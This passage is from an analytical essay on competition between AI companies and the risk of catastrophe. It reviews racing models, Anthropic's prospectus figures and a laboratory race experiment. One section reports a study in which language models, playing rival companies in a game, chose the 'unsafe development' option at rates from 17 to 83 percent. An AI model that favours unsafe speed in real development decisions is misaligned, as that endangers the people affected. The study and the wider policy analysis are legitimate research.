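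The fit also fails when the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months. Gan holds the total danger constant, so a shorter takeoff makes each month of exposure more dangerous. With a nine-month takeoff, the loss from another month of exposure is 6.4 percent, against 2.6 percent in the baseline. A company whose rivals put 50 percent of their computing power into research would then do better by either almost stopping or going as fast as possible. When Gan keeps κ at its baseline value instead of refitting it, the companies put 95 percent of their computing power into research and finish in seven months. This makes the model less useful for explaining the crunch period, which Cotra says might last only six months. The model also fails if a year's pause at the start would do too little to reduce the danger, or if nearly all the danger comes from having models in use and hardly any from training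 new ones.

Two further simplifications affect how much of the companies' behavior the speed prize has to explain. The model fixes safety effort at 5 percent, so companies can't respond to danger by increasing it. Companies also earn nothing in the model from serving customers, so if they could increase safety effort, they would, by moving that computing power to safety research at no loss.

Including the missing customer revenue could change the result in either direction. Chips that a company takes away from research can serve paying customers, which is a reason to slow down. But a newer model usually sells better than an old one, which is a reason to hurry. Suppose the second effect is larger, and a company loses 1 percent of its stake for each month of delay instead of 0.25 percent. V at 50 percent research would still be 8.3 percent, since it depends only on the danger and the pace of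 progress. Impatience and the uncounted risk would account for 3 percentage points of that, leaving 5.3 for the speed prize instead of 7.5. Companies acting together would also want to go faster than in Gan's baseline, because part of the gain from speed would be new business rather than business taken from rivals.

The outcome depends a good deal on the size of the prize. If the contest is half as strong as Gan assumes, the racing companies put 8 percent of their computing power into research and the probability of catastrophe is 49 percent. If it is twice as strong, they put in the maximum of 95 percent and the probability is 81 percent.

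### What a newer model earns

Anthropic's prospectus contains some of the best public figures on the rewards for a newer model. *Anthropic's S-1*, from the finance newsletter OnlyCFO, quotes a statement that more than 80 percent of revenue from July to September 2026 came from models released since the start of April. Media reports cited in Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* put the quarter's revenue at $16.8 billion, so these models must have earned over $13 billion. A company that depends this heavily on products less than half a year old can't stop developing new models for long.

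However, the figure overstates the speed prize. If Anthropic had released nothing in those six months, many of its customers would have kept paying for the previous model. Others would have left for a rival, and only their spending counts toward the prize as Gan uses the term. The prospectus doesn't include an estimate of how large either group would have been.

Anthropic's uneven growth in 2026 gives a rough idea of what happens when a company falls behind. Its revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, then another 45 percent in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with rivals'. Users disliked several versions of its Opus model, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. If he is right, Anthropic grew much less because it lost the lead. It still added more than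 $5 billion in quarterly revenue during that period, which would be unlikely for a second-place company in a winner-take-all market. Understanding AI offers another possible explanation, that demand for some of Anthropic's products was approaching saturation. In that case, the slowdown is weak evidence of the effect of falling behind rivals.

Customers can leave quickly. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage-based charges, and Muppidi and Hirsch add that many customers have no long-term contract. Five customers supply about a quarter of revenue, so losing a few of them would hurt the company.

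Anthropic's existing customers have so far mostly bought more. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that a group of customers who spent $100 a year earlier would now be spending about $900, even counting those who had cut back or left. This growth doesn't necessarily show strong loyalty. The definition behind the figure, which OnlyCFO reproduces, leaves out individual subscribers on Anthropic's fixed-price plans. Spending on AI was also growing fast everywhere, so a customer who spent nine times as much with Anthropic and twenty times as much with a competitor would still raise the figure.

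Open-weight models' share of text traffic on Vercel, a platform for building and running software, rose from 13 percent in April 2026 to more than half in August, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the money spent there. Developers apparently sent a lot of routine work to cheap models but kept paying for Claude where quality mattered. If so, a company that is first to release a better model can charge a high price for difficult work but soon loses the easy work to whoever charges least.

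### The case that leads are too brief to matter

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many test results into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder reports from the same data that the lead changed hands 17 times after February 2024 and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

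Because these counts are for models, they go up even when a company replaces its own best model and keeps the lead, so companies may have led for longer than seven weeks at a time. The index also can't cover models that companies use internally but haven't released.

Even in Gan's model, a seven-week lead is worth relatively little. Against two evenly matched rivals, it raises a company's chance of winning the prize from 33 to 36 percent, which in the dollar example is worth about $8 billion, or 4 percent of the company's stake. But because the company counts only a third of the danger, it would take the lead unless doing so added more than about 12 percent to the industry's cumulative risk. A small gain can therefore produce a dangerous race if companies ignore enough of the risk.

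Companies have also recovered after trailing by much longer. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, when GPT-4 was ahead of every other model, and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. One recovery can't refute Gan's assumption, since he gives a company with a year's lead over two equally placed rivals only a 55 percent chance of winning. But it shows that the longest lead since GPT-4's release didn't keep competitors out of the market.

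Open models limit how long a company can charge for something nobody else has. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models had been about four months behind the best closed ones on average. Prices have fallen accordingly. Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July 2026, Anthropic cut the price of Opus by 20 percent in September, and the Chinese company Moonshot was selling a model at half the price of Anthropic's latest. The economist Brad DeLong argues in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI* that if the top model's edge has really shrunk from 26 to 6 percent on Epoch's index, the market is no longer winner-take-all. Profits would then go to companies that build useful systems around their customers' data, whichever model they use.

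In the extreme case Gan describes, every company immediately publishes its capability findings, so no company can get ahead and each company's research moves a single shared frontier. Both reasons for racing would disappear, and the companies would slow to the pace a common rule would set. A four-month delay is far from that case, because the leader can still spend those months selling something open models can't match. Gan doesn't account for foreign rivals, who would also see the published findings.

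Short leads can even increase the pressure to hurry, because a company that misses one round has to compete with models that cost almost nothing. This would be particularly painful for Anthropic. Yeni Şafak puts its commitments for chips and servers since late 2025 at $417 billion or more, nearly 13 years of revenue at the early 2026 rate. OnlyCFO points out that customers can cut their spending much faster than Anthropic can cut these obligations. But the company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it could afford to lose some sales during a delay. It would be in difficulty if the delay persuaded customers to stay away for good.

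### The case that leads compound

Each version of Claude helps Anthropic build the next. In an amended prospectus quoted in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the company told investors that the computing power it devotes to internal use "compounds these gains" and strengthens its leadership position. At the prices customers pay, the value of this internal use overtook Anthropic's monthly payroll, excluding pay in shares, in April 2026. It rose more than 250-fold between January and September. By then Claude was writing more than 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code, and the daily volume of code per engineer was over 45 times the 2024 average.

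These numbers measure how much Anthropic uses Claude, but they are much weaker evidence of how far that use speeds up research. Engineers who produce 45 times as much code have not made 45 times as much progress, and METR's estimate for the company was closer to a doubling in a year. A company about to sell shares also has a reason to describe its advantage as self-reinforcing. Even so, Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making this loop the core of the business plan, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals without it. He also concludes that Anthropic will not pace its development unless the whole industry does, which is how a company would act if it believed the warning.

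Faster progress does not by itself lengthen a lead. A follower that repeats each of the leader's steps three months later stays three months behind, however fast both accelerate. But a three-month lead becomes more valuable as the takeoff nears its end. For the lead to grow in months, the leader must have something the follower will lack when it reaches the same point, such as extra chips bought with the leader's earlier profits.

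Copying can shorten the lead a company gains from speed. Anthropic disclosed that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue for the year came from companies using its products against its rules. OnlyCFO believes most of this revenue came from distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Competitors can distil a model only if they have access to it, so a company that kept its best model for internal research would probably stay ahead for longer. It would lose sales from that model, so this makes sense only if it expects the internal gains to be worth more.

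The speed that would make a lead so valuable would also leave less time to check each model. Anthropic admitted in its prospectus that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company told investors it expected its work on safety techniques to keep these risks manageable.

The record of short leads dates from when people did most of the research, so it can't be used to determine what a lead would be worth once AI does most of it. A company also doesn't have to be sure that leads will compound before it changes its behaviour. In the dollar example, a company that saw a one-in-ten chance of the next seven-week lead permanently deciding the contest would value that chance at $20 billion, more than twice what such a lead is worth at Gan's baseline.

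## The number of rivals and the distance between them

How hard a company races depends on what a lead is worth, how many rivals it has and how close they are. Governments can influence the last two, for example by blocking a merger or restricting who may buy advanced chips. It would help them to know whether a market is safer with fewer companies, and whether it is safer with a clear leader.

### A race decided by capability minus safety

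Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman took up this problem in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 report that appeared in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016 and became the starting point for many later models. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and some maximum, μ, and each team then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

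capability − safety

and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. If it isn't safe, everyone suffers the disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference, because only the winner finishes.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The number e measures hostility, from 0, where a team is just as happy for a rival to win safely, to 1, where it considers that no better than a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses a similar model for companies and explains that a company might prefer a rival's victory to a disaster because being first may not be worth much, or because the disaster might threaten the wider economy the company depends on.

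Suppose that two teams know each other's capability and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can win only by choosing slightly less than s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore cuts its precautions and overtakes if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, which is the same as

s > Δ/e

The leader can maintain a safety level of at most Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the level of hostility. With a lead of 0.3 and full hostility (e = 1), the maximum safety level is 0.3 and the probability of disaster is 70 percent. If hostility falls to 0.5, the maximum rises to 0.6 and the probability of disaster falls to 40 percent. Doubling the lead instead would have the same effect.

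More teams usually mean more danger. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), up to the maximum of 1, where μ is the importance of skill relative to skimping on safety in deciding the race, and e is the hostility between teams. With μ at 3 and full hostility (e = 1), three teams take every precaution, but six teams take only half, and the probability of disaster is 50 percent. The danger is greater when μ is small, because skimping on safety then does more to decide the race. But if teams know their own capability and have little hostility toward each other, an extra team can reduce the danger, because a larger field is more likely to include a team good enough to win while being careful.

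Knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. For two fully hostile teams with μ at 3, the rules above give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, 15 percent if each knows its own, and 30 percent if each knows both. A team that learns it is weak has little chance of winning unless it cuts its precautions, and a team that learns its rival is close behind risks losing if it is careful. AI companies publish test scores with every release, so they are nearer to the case where each team knows both capabilities, except for unreleased models.

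### Splitting the industry among more companies

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They find that when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of it goes to speed, so artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

A simple example, not taken from that paper, shows why this might happen. Suppose each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's spending on speed. If one of two equal firms spends 10 percent more on speed, its chance of winning rises by about 5 percent, from 50 to 52.4. If one of six equal firms does the same, its chance rises by about 8 percent, from 16.7 to 18. The smaller firm gains proportionally more because its rivals hold a larger part of the market, so it has more to take.

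Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms expect to gain from reaching AGI only below a critical market size. Above it, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had raced, so the firm may as well race and hope to win. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the catastrophe enters every player's payoff in the same way and cancels out of the decision about when to deploy, so even an enormous loss deters nobody. In Gan's model, by contrast, companies do respond to danger, because a company that slows its own research makes everyone's survival more likely.

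In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it adds to the danger depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical size. With few firms, extra resources may allow more safety work as well as more speed. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A new entrant can also help if it behaves differently from the others. UChicago Harris reports that, in the model, a public project that prioritized safety over speed could encourage private firms to be more careful.

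Gan also finds that companies race harder when there are more of them, though he sets up the comparison differently. In his model, the number of companies doesn't change how many chips each one has or the danger for the whole industry at a given speed. A fourth company therefore reduces each company's share of the danger from a third to a quarter, so each takes less account of the harm it does. Each company also has one more rival to win the prize from. Both changes raise what Gan calls the racing hurdle, the fall in cumulative risk needed to persuade a company to accept one more month of delay.

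| Number of companies | Racing hurdle (% a month) | Computing power for research (%) | Length of takeoff (months) | Probability of catastrophe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 11 | 28 | 53 |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| 4 | 10.6 | 95 | 15 | 81 |

Four companies would go even faster if safety research didn't take a fixed 5 percent of computing power. All three rows use the contest strength that Gan fitted to a three-company race.

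Gan also tries assuming that each company brings its own fixed amount of danger, since it is odd to assume that a company's models become less dangerous because another company has entered the market. A newcomer then doesn't change how much of its own danger a company counts, so its effect on a company's pace depends only on whether it makes a head start more valuable. In the earlier dollar example, a month's head start is worth $5 billion to each of three companies, or 2.5 percent of its stake. With four companies, each one's expected share of the $300 billion prize falls from $100 billion to $75 billion, and the month is worth about $4.2 billion, or 2.4 percent of a smaller stake, so each company slows down a little when the fourth arrives.

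Four companies can pose more total risk than three, even if each of the four moves slightly more slowly. In Gan's calculations for one to five companies, the total risk rises with each added company. He doesn't claim that this must always happen, and the total could fall if a newcomer made the others slow down enough.

These results are only a limited guide to the effects of mergers. When Gan reduces the number of companies from three to two, the third company's chips disappear with it. If two of the three merged instead, the new company would have twice as many chips as its remaining rival. Under Gan's assumption that quadrupling computing power doubles the pace of research, the merged company would get through the takeoff in about 14 months instead of 18 if it still put half its chips into research. It would have to cut that share to a quarter to avoid going faster than before. The model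 used by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues is closer to a merger because it has a fixed pool of resources, which stays in the industry when the number of companies falls.

### If every company published its findings

Companies could also stop competing for a lead without any of them leaving the market. In Gan's extreme case of open source, immediate publication removes both reasons for racing and slows companies to the pace a common rule would set.

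A company that shares everything can arrive a month earlier only if its rivals do too, so its stake is exposed to all the added danger. Awarding the prize by lottery would slow three companies less than sharing would, because each would still consider only a third of the danger from its own research.

Gan points out that real releases would do less because they come late and foreign companies can read them too unless access is limited. A company can also keep some of its research private, which gives it a reason to speed up again.

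*Racing to the Precipice* suggests a further problem with sharing research. In its model, two hostile teams with identical capability, and so no lead (Δ = 0), take no precautions, because either could win by being slightly less careful than the other. Gan's companies can't do this because he fixes their safety effort. Real companies that shared all their research could still compete by testing for two weeks when a rival tested for three. Publishing findings would then reduce competition over discoveries but not over release dates.

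### Followers who gamble

A government might want to help the leader of a race get further ahead so that the leader can be more careful. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft paper about races between states, finds that whether this is right depends on the follower. In the paper's model, two states learn about a dangerous technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, use a weaker version that it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can build. Using the most powerful version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both of them.

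Suppose a follower will certainly lose if it waits, but could use its technology now with a 40 percent chance of winning and an 11 percent chance of disaster. It would rather gamble if it thinks losing is more than about a fifth as bad as the disaster. If its chance of winning were only 4 percent, losing would have to be almost three quarters as bad. These figures simplify the draft's model, but the follower's decision in that model also depends on how much it minds losing and how likely it is to win from behind.

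The follower waits when hostility is moderate or when it is too weak to have much chance, and the race is then safer with a gap than with a tie. A strong and hostile follower gambles. It would be less dangerous if it caught up, because it could then get the same performance from a version it understood better. In one of the draft's examples, catching up lowers the risk of disaster from 11 to 1 percent per attempt. A reckless follower can also make the leader take more risk, since the leader may try to win before the follower causes a disaster.

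Stafford and colleagues conclude that the overall danger is often lowest when the follower has no real chance, and that a weak follower becomes more reckless as it starts to catch up. In their three-player version of the model, two leaders and one follower can be safer than either a three-way tie or a single leader if hostility and the follower's chances are both intermediate. The effect of the number of rivals therefore depends on the distance between them.

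The two models give different results for large leads because they treat luck differently. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the highest score always wins, so a team far enough behind can't win even if it takes no precautions. In the draft, a follower can still win by luck. The draft is probably the closer match for AI companies a few months apart, since a follower might suddenly take the lead with a new training method.

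How much a company minds losing is harder to judge. Anthropic added billions of dollars in revenue while its models compared poorly with OpenAI's, so coming second in an ordinary quarter is far from disastrous. Coming second in a crunch period could be much worse if the winner kept its lead permanently. A company that was a careful follower in normal times might then start to gamble, even if its general tolerance for risk hadn't increased.

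### People who fell behind in an experiment

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Pairs of participants played rival companies. In each round, both chose at the same time between safe development, which advanced them 1 step, and unsafe development, which advanced them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one, so the average length was nine rounds.

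The player who had gone further won 100 units, and tied players split the prize. A winner then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. In a nine-round race with the 90 percent maximum, someone who always chose unsafe against a rival who always chose safe would earn about 12 units on average. If both always chose safe, each would get 59.

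Participants often chose unsafe, even at the 90 percent maximum. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and that their attitude to risk, measured with a separate gambling task, would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers later added a 10 percent group, which did behave differently from the others, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. One caption reports more unsafe play in the two higher-risk groups, while the regression estimates indicate less.

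The rival's last move was the best predictor of a participant's choice. Among participants who had just played safe, the odds of choosing unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen unsafe. Position also mattered, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen safe, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out each participant's first choice. After choosing unsafe themselves, participants who were behind were estimated to be slightly less likely to choose unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment should test them before anyone relies on them.

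The rules may also have encouraged participants who were behind to gamble, because only winners and tied players faced the setback. A losing participant could choose unsafe in every round and risk nothing unless they caught up. One participant's recklessness also never destroyed the other's earnings, whereas a catastrophe at one AI company could harm all of them. The experiment is better evidence that people copy a rival's risky moves than that falling behind makes companies dangerous.

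In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) repeated the game with seven language models as players. Over the first five rounds, the human participants had chosen the unsafe option 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent. Each model tended to vary little in how it played, while people played very differently from one another.

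The researchers also ran races with three to five players, using two of the models. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33 percent when it was last. For GPT-5.4-nano the figures were 84 and 87 percent, so position made hardly any difference. When the prompt described GPT-5-nano's executive as fond of risk, leaders chose unsafe more often than players in last place. Pham and colleagues think this is probably because unsafe moves put a player in the lead.

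More players did not consistently mean more unsafe choices. GPT-5-nano's rate of unsafe choices was 16 percent with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. The payoffs in each round also changed with the number of players, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of competition. It is unclear whether the models understood the game. In a separate check, another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. The results may matter if companies let AI agents make decisions about development, but they are weak evidence of how people running a company would behave.

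### What fewer companies would cost

In Gan's model, a single company would be as cautious as three companies under a common rule, because it would have no rival to take the prize from and would take into account all the danger to its own business. But the model leaves out customers, and Dziuda acknowledges that competition often benefits consumers and encourages innovation. AI companies cut their prices sharply in 2026 while competing for business, and a company without rivals would have had much less reason to.

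Some safety effort also depends on having rivals. A business customer unhappy with a model's repeated mistakes can threaten to switch only if there is another good model. A researcher who objects to a company's practices can move to similar work elsewhere only if another organization does it. A monopoly could therefore move more slowly and take more care over catastrophic risks, but be careless about the everyday failures that customers now punish.

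Concentration would also give a few people more power. If only one company had AI good enough to do most AI research, its managers could decide who used that AI and on what terms. A government that depended on the company for defence could not easily threaten to shut it down. If the company kept its best models for internal use, outsiders would have no comparable model to help them check its claims or defend themselves. If its managers were wrong about the danger, no competitor could show it.

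Governments would also struggle to reverse a merger once the companies had combined their chips, staff and models. Three companies that slowed down together could be as cautious in Gan's model as one company alone, and they could still compete for customers, as long as none of them could gain by secretly speeding up.

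## When rivals can hold back together

In Gan's model, companies choose a pace at the start and keep to it, so none can slow down on condition that the others do the same. Real companies can watch each other and respond. If company A slows down and company B follows, A loses little ground, and if B races on, A can speed up again. Restraint can last without a law if each company earns more by holding back alongside its rival than by breaking away and starting a race.

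### Three levels of risk

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* works out when two companies are in that position. In its model, each company can change its speed at any time, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (a full race). A safety threshold, the level of capability that people know how to handle, rises at a steady speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the leading company is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk generally grows the further above it the company gets. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. A pause doesn't remove the danger immediately, because capability already built stays dangerous until the threshold catches up.

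A company's profit at any moment is

e^(αA − βB)

where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate β, so both companies gain when they advance together.

Pacing here means advancing at speed g, level with the threshold. If both companies race instead, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If only one races, its profits grow faster by (1 − g)α, because its rival isn't taking back part of the gain. The outcome depends on how these two gains compare with λ, the risk of disaster per unit of time in a race that starts at the threshold:

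- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and lasting joint restraint is not. Both companies earn more by racing together than by pacing together.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are stable. The companies earn more by pacing together, but a company whose rival will race whatever happens does better to race too.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, restraint is stable and an all-out race is not. Even a leader whose rival never slows down gains by pacing for a short time before it races again.

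The risk has to be very high before companies restrain themselves for profit alone. Suppose racing would make both companies' profits grow 30 percentage points a year faster than pacing would. With a constant risk above the threshold, joint restraint could last only if λ were at least 0.3 a year, which is a 26 percent chance of disaster in the first year of racing. Two assumptions push this figure up. Profits in the model grow exponentially forever, which makes racing more rewarding than it would be in a market that eventually fills up. The companies also care only about their own lost profits, and would hold back at a lower risk if they counted harm to outsiders.

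### One slowdown with two possible results

In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. λ is 0.9, which puts the example in the middle case. A period is the time a racing company takes to gain one unit of capability, and the companies discount future profits at a rate of 3 a period. The leader is at the safety threshold and 0.1 units ahead of the follower. It can race, or it can pace for a fifth of a period while the follower catches up.

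Suppose the leader is earning profits of 1,000 a period. The table gives the present value of its future profits, discounted for delay and the chance of disaster. The first and last values come directly from the paper, and its formulas give the middle one.

| What the leader does | What the follower does | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Races | Races but never catches up | 345 |
| Slows down, then paces | Catches up, then paces | 370 |
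| Slows down, then races | Catches up, then keeps racing | 340 |

If the leader slows down, it gains 25 if the follower also holds back and loses 5 if the follower races. It should slow down if it thinks the follower has more than about a one-in-six chance of holding back. If it is sure that the follower will race, it should race too, even though both would be better off if neither did.

### Why restraint is harder to arrange early

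The three cases suggest that joint restraint is hardest to sustain while the danger still looks small, which is when companies would have to prepare for a crunch period. This is an inference, since the model has no crunch period. In Gan's scenario, for example, the risk from racing rises fifteenfold, from about 0.28 a year during the first 15 months of the takeoff to 4.2 a year during the last three. Capability also grows about five times as fast in those last three months. If profits follow capability, the reward for speed rises by the same factor, and the risk becomes about three times as large relative to the reward. Two companies that had no commercial reason to hold back at the start could have one by the end.

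Waiting for that moment is dangerous, because companies that race early, while the risk is low, may by then be too far past the safety threshold to hold back. In the paper's example, with a constant risk of 0.9 above the threshold, two evenly matched companies will pause only if safety research can catch up within about 0.12 periods. By comparison, companies that raced from the threshold would survive for 1.1 periods on average. If safety research needs longer than 0.12 periods, the companies keep racing, because a pause would slow their growth and still leave them exposed to the danger they had already created.

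Faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain, mainly because pacing companies can then advance faster and give up less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.2 and 0.4. Companies facing a constant risk of 0.45 would have raced before the change, whatever they said to each other, but after it an all-out race would not be stable. Patience also helps if risk grows with distance from the threshold, because patient companies give more weight to the high risks later in a race. However, the companies in the model don't choose how fast safety advances or pay for it.

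### A rival that cannot see the stop

All of this assumes that each company knows immediately what the other is doing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies what happens when companies learn this late. In its model, two companies develop at full speed until each decides to stop, and a company that stops can't start again. Only development is dangerous, so once both have stopped, they keep their profits and face no further risk.

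If two rival companies can see each other's moves immediately, their race goes no further than the point where the risk of another step outweighs the profit from taking it while the other stands still. A company that stops there knows that its rival will see it stop and then have no reason to continue either.

If news that a company has stopped reaches its rival late, the company that stops first loses customers while the rival keeps improving. The danger also continues, because the rival is still developing. If the delay is long enough, neither company benefits from stopping alone, and both may race until a disaster happens. They could still stop together if each expected the other to.

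When news travels faster, stopping first beats racing forever, but stopping second is better still. This makes the race a war of attrition, a contest in which each side loses by continuing but hopes that the other will give up first. In an example from the paper, racing carries a risk of 1 a period and the discount rate is 0.1. A company's own progress makes its profits grow by 0.5 a period, and its rival's progress reduces that growth by 0.25. If each company now earns 100 a period and news of a stop takes one period on average to arrive, the formulas give these values:

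| What happens | Value to the company |
|---|---|
| Both race until disaster | 118 |
| It stops first, and the rival stops on hearing the news | 468 |
| The rival has just stopped, and it stops on hearing the news | 688 |
| Both stop now | 1,000 |

Stopping second is worth about 220 more to a company than stopping first. If news that a rival has stopped takes only a tenth of a period to arrive, the difference shrinks to about 63, but each moment that both keep racing is as dangerous as before. Companies that would hear quickly therefore don't wait long for each other to stop, and Fudenberg and Koh show that the extra distance they race shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

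A company may also doubt that its rival would ever stop. In the same example, with an average delay of two periods, if each company thinks the chance that the other is willing to stop is below about 9 percent, both always race to disaster. Between 9 and 17 percent, they may either stop together at once or race forever. Above 17 percent, stopping first is worthwhile against a rival that would otherwise race on. If each puts the chance at 50 percent, the probability that two willing companies race forever is at most about 4 percent.

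These requirements are low because, in the example, racing is certain to end in disaster and stopping removes all the danger. In reality, there are more rivals and the benefits of stopping are less certain. If a company has four rivals and each independently has a 90 percent chance of joining a halt, the chance that all four join is only 66 percent. Fudenberg and Koh call a company that never stops "crazy", but a company that sincerely believes the danger is small would behave the same way, and its rivals would have the same reason not to trust it.

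When companies barely trust each other, a little more transparency about whether they have stopped could even be worse than none. Suppose each company sees about an 8 percent chance that the other is willing to stop. If news that a rival has stopped takes more than about 2.3 periods to arrive, they can still stop together on an agreed date, because waiting to check would expose a company to the danger for a long time. If the news takes between about 0.56 and 2.3 periods, the danger of waiting is low enough that both prefer to wait, so neither stops and they race until disaster. Below about 0.56 periods, stopping first becomes worthwhile.

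The two papers also differ about what a stop achieves. Fudenberg and Koh note that if existing technology remained dangerous after development stopped, companies would respond to how fast the risk was growing rather than how high it was. A severe but constant danger would then give them no reason to stop, since they would face it either way. AI models already in use can cause harm, so this seriously limits the idea that greater danger makes restraint easier. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a pause eventually reduces the danger because safety research catches up, and companies can resume if a rival breaks away. Such a pause is closer to a temporary delay like the one Anthropic announced in late 2026.

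### A prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* calls the companies' position "the classic prisoner's dilemma". In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had cooperated. Companies A and B in the invented example at the start are in this position. In a trust problem, each side prefers to cooperate if the other does, and defects only because it fears the other will defect.

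The same two companies can face either problem, depending on what they can see. Return to the example with a constant risk of 0.9 above the safety threshold, and suppose that the companies start level at the threshold, each earning 1,000 a period. If each must choose one speed in advance and keep to it forever, the profit formula gives these values:

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A 400, B 400 | A 256, B 417 |
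| **A races** | A 417, B 256 | A 345, B 345 |

If B never reacts to A's speed, this is a prisoner's dilemma, because A does better by racing whatever B does. But if B can see A's speed and would start racing as soon as A did, A can't get the 417. It has to choose between 400 from pacing and 345 from racing, so it paces as long as it trusts B to do the same. People in the laboratory race described earlier also tended to answer a rival's unsafe move with one of their own, and that kind of response makes racing first unprofitable.

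*Cooperating against Catastrophe* considers a case in which each company sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, after a fixed delay. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a company can build before its rival responds. In the example, joint restraint survives if the delay is at most about 0.6 periods. After that long, a company that had secretly raced would be earning about 84 percent more than if it had held back. Restraint fails at any delay if the risk is below the lower cutoff, and holds at any delay if the risk is above the upper cutoff.

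The remedy depends on the level of risk to the companies' own profits. When that risk is low, both prefer to race, so better information about each other would not slow them down. A binding rule could, and so could making them pay for harm to outsiders. At intermediate risk, they need to see each other's progress quickly and have some reason to expect restraint in return. Talks and outside checks could then be enough, though Amodei warns that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support.

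Statements by company leaders don't show which case applies. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would favour a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and Amodei agreed. Fudenberg and Koh take this as a sign that each company would slow down if its rivals did. But people in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer that everyone cooperates. The test would be whether a company would keep its word if it were sure that its rivals had stopped and could not see what it was doing. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition for an international framework to slow development. They said that competitive pressure prevents any company from slowing down alone, which is also true in both cases.

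### What rivals would have to see

A company that watches only its rival's releases gets outdated information, which can be misleading, as METR's November 2026 report on progress at Anthropic shows. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace of progress hadn't changed, apart from a single jump. The near doubling that METR estimated becomes clear only when the comparison includes unreleased models.

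To know whether a rival was pacing, a company would need to know about at least three things before release:

- Computing power: how many chips the rival uses for training and research and how many serve its customers. A company can't race without chips, but a count of chips alone doesn't reveal their purpose.
- Training runs: when each large run starts, how big it is and how well the model does on tests along the way.
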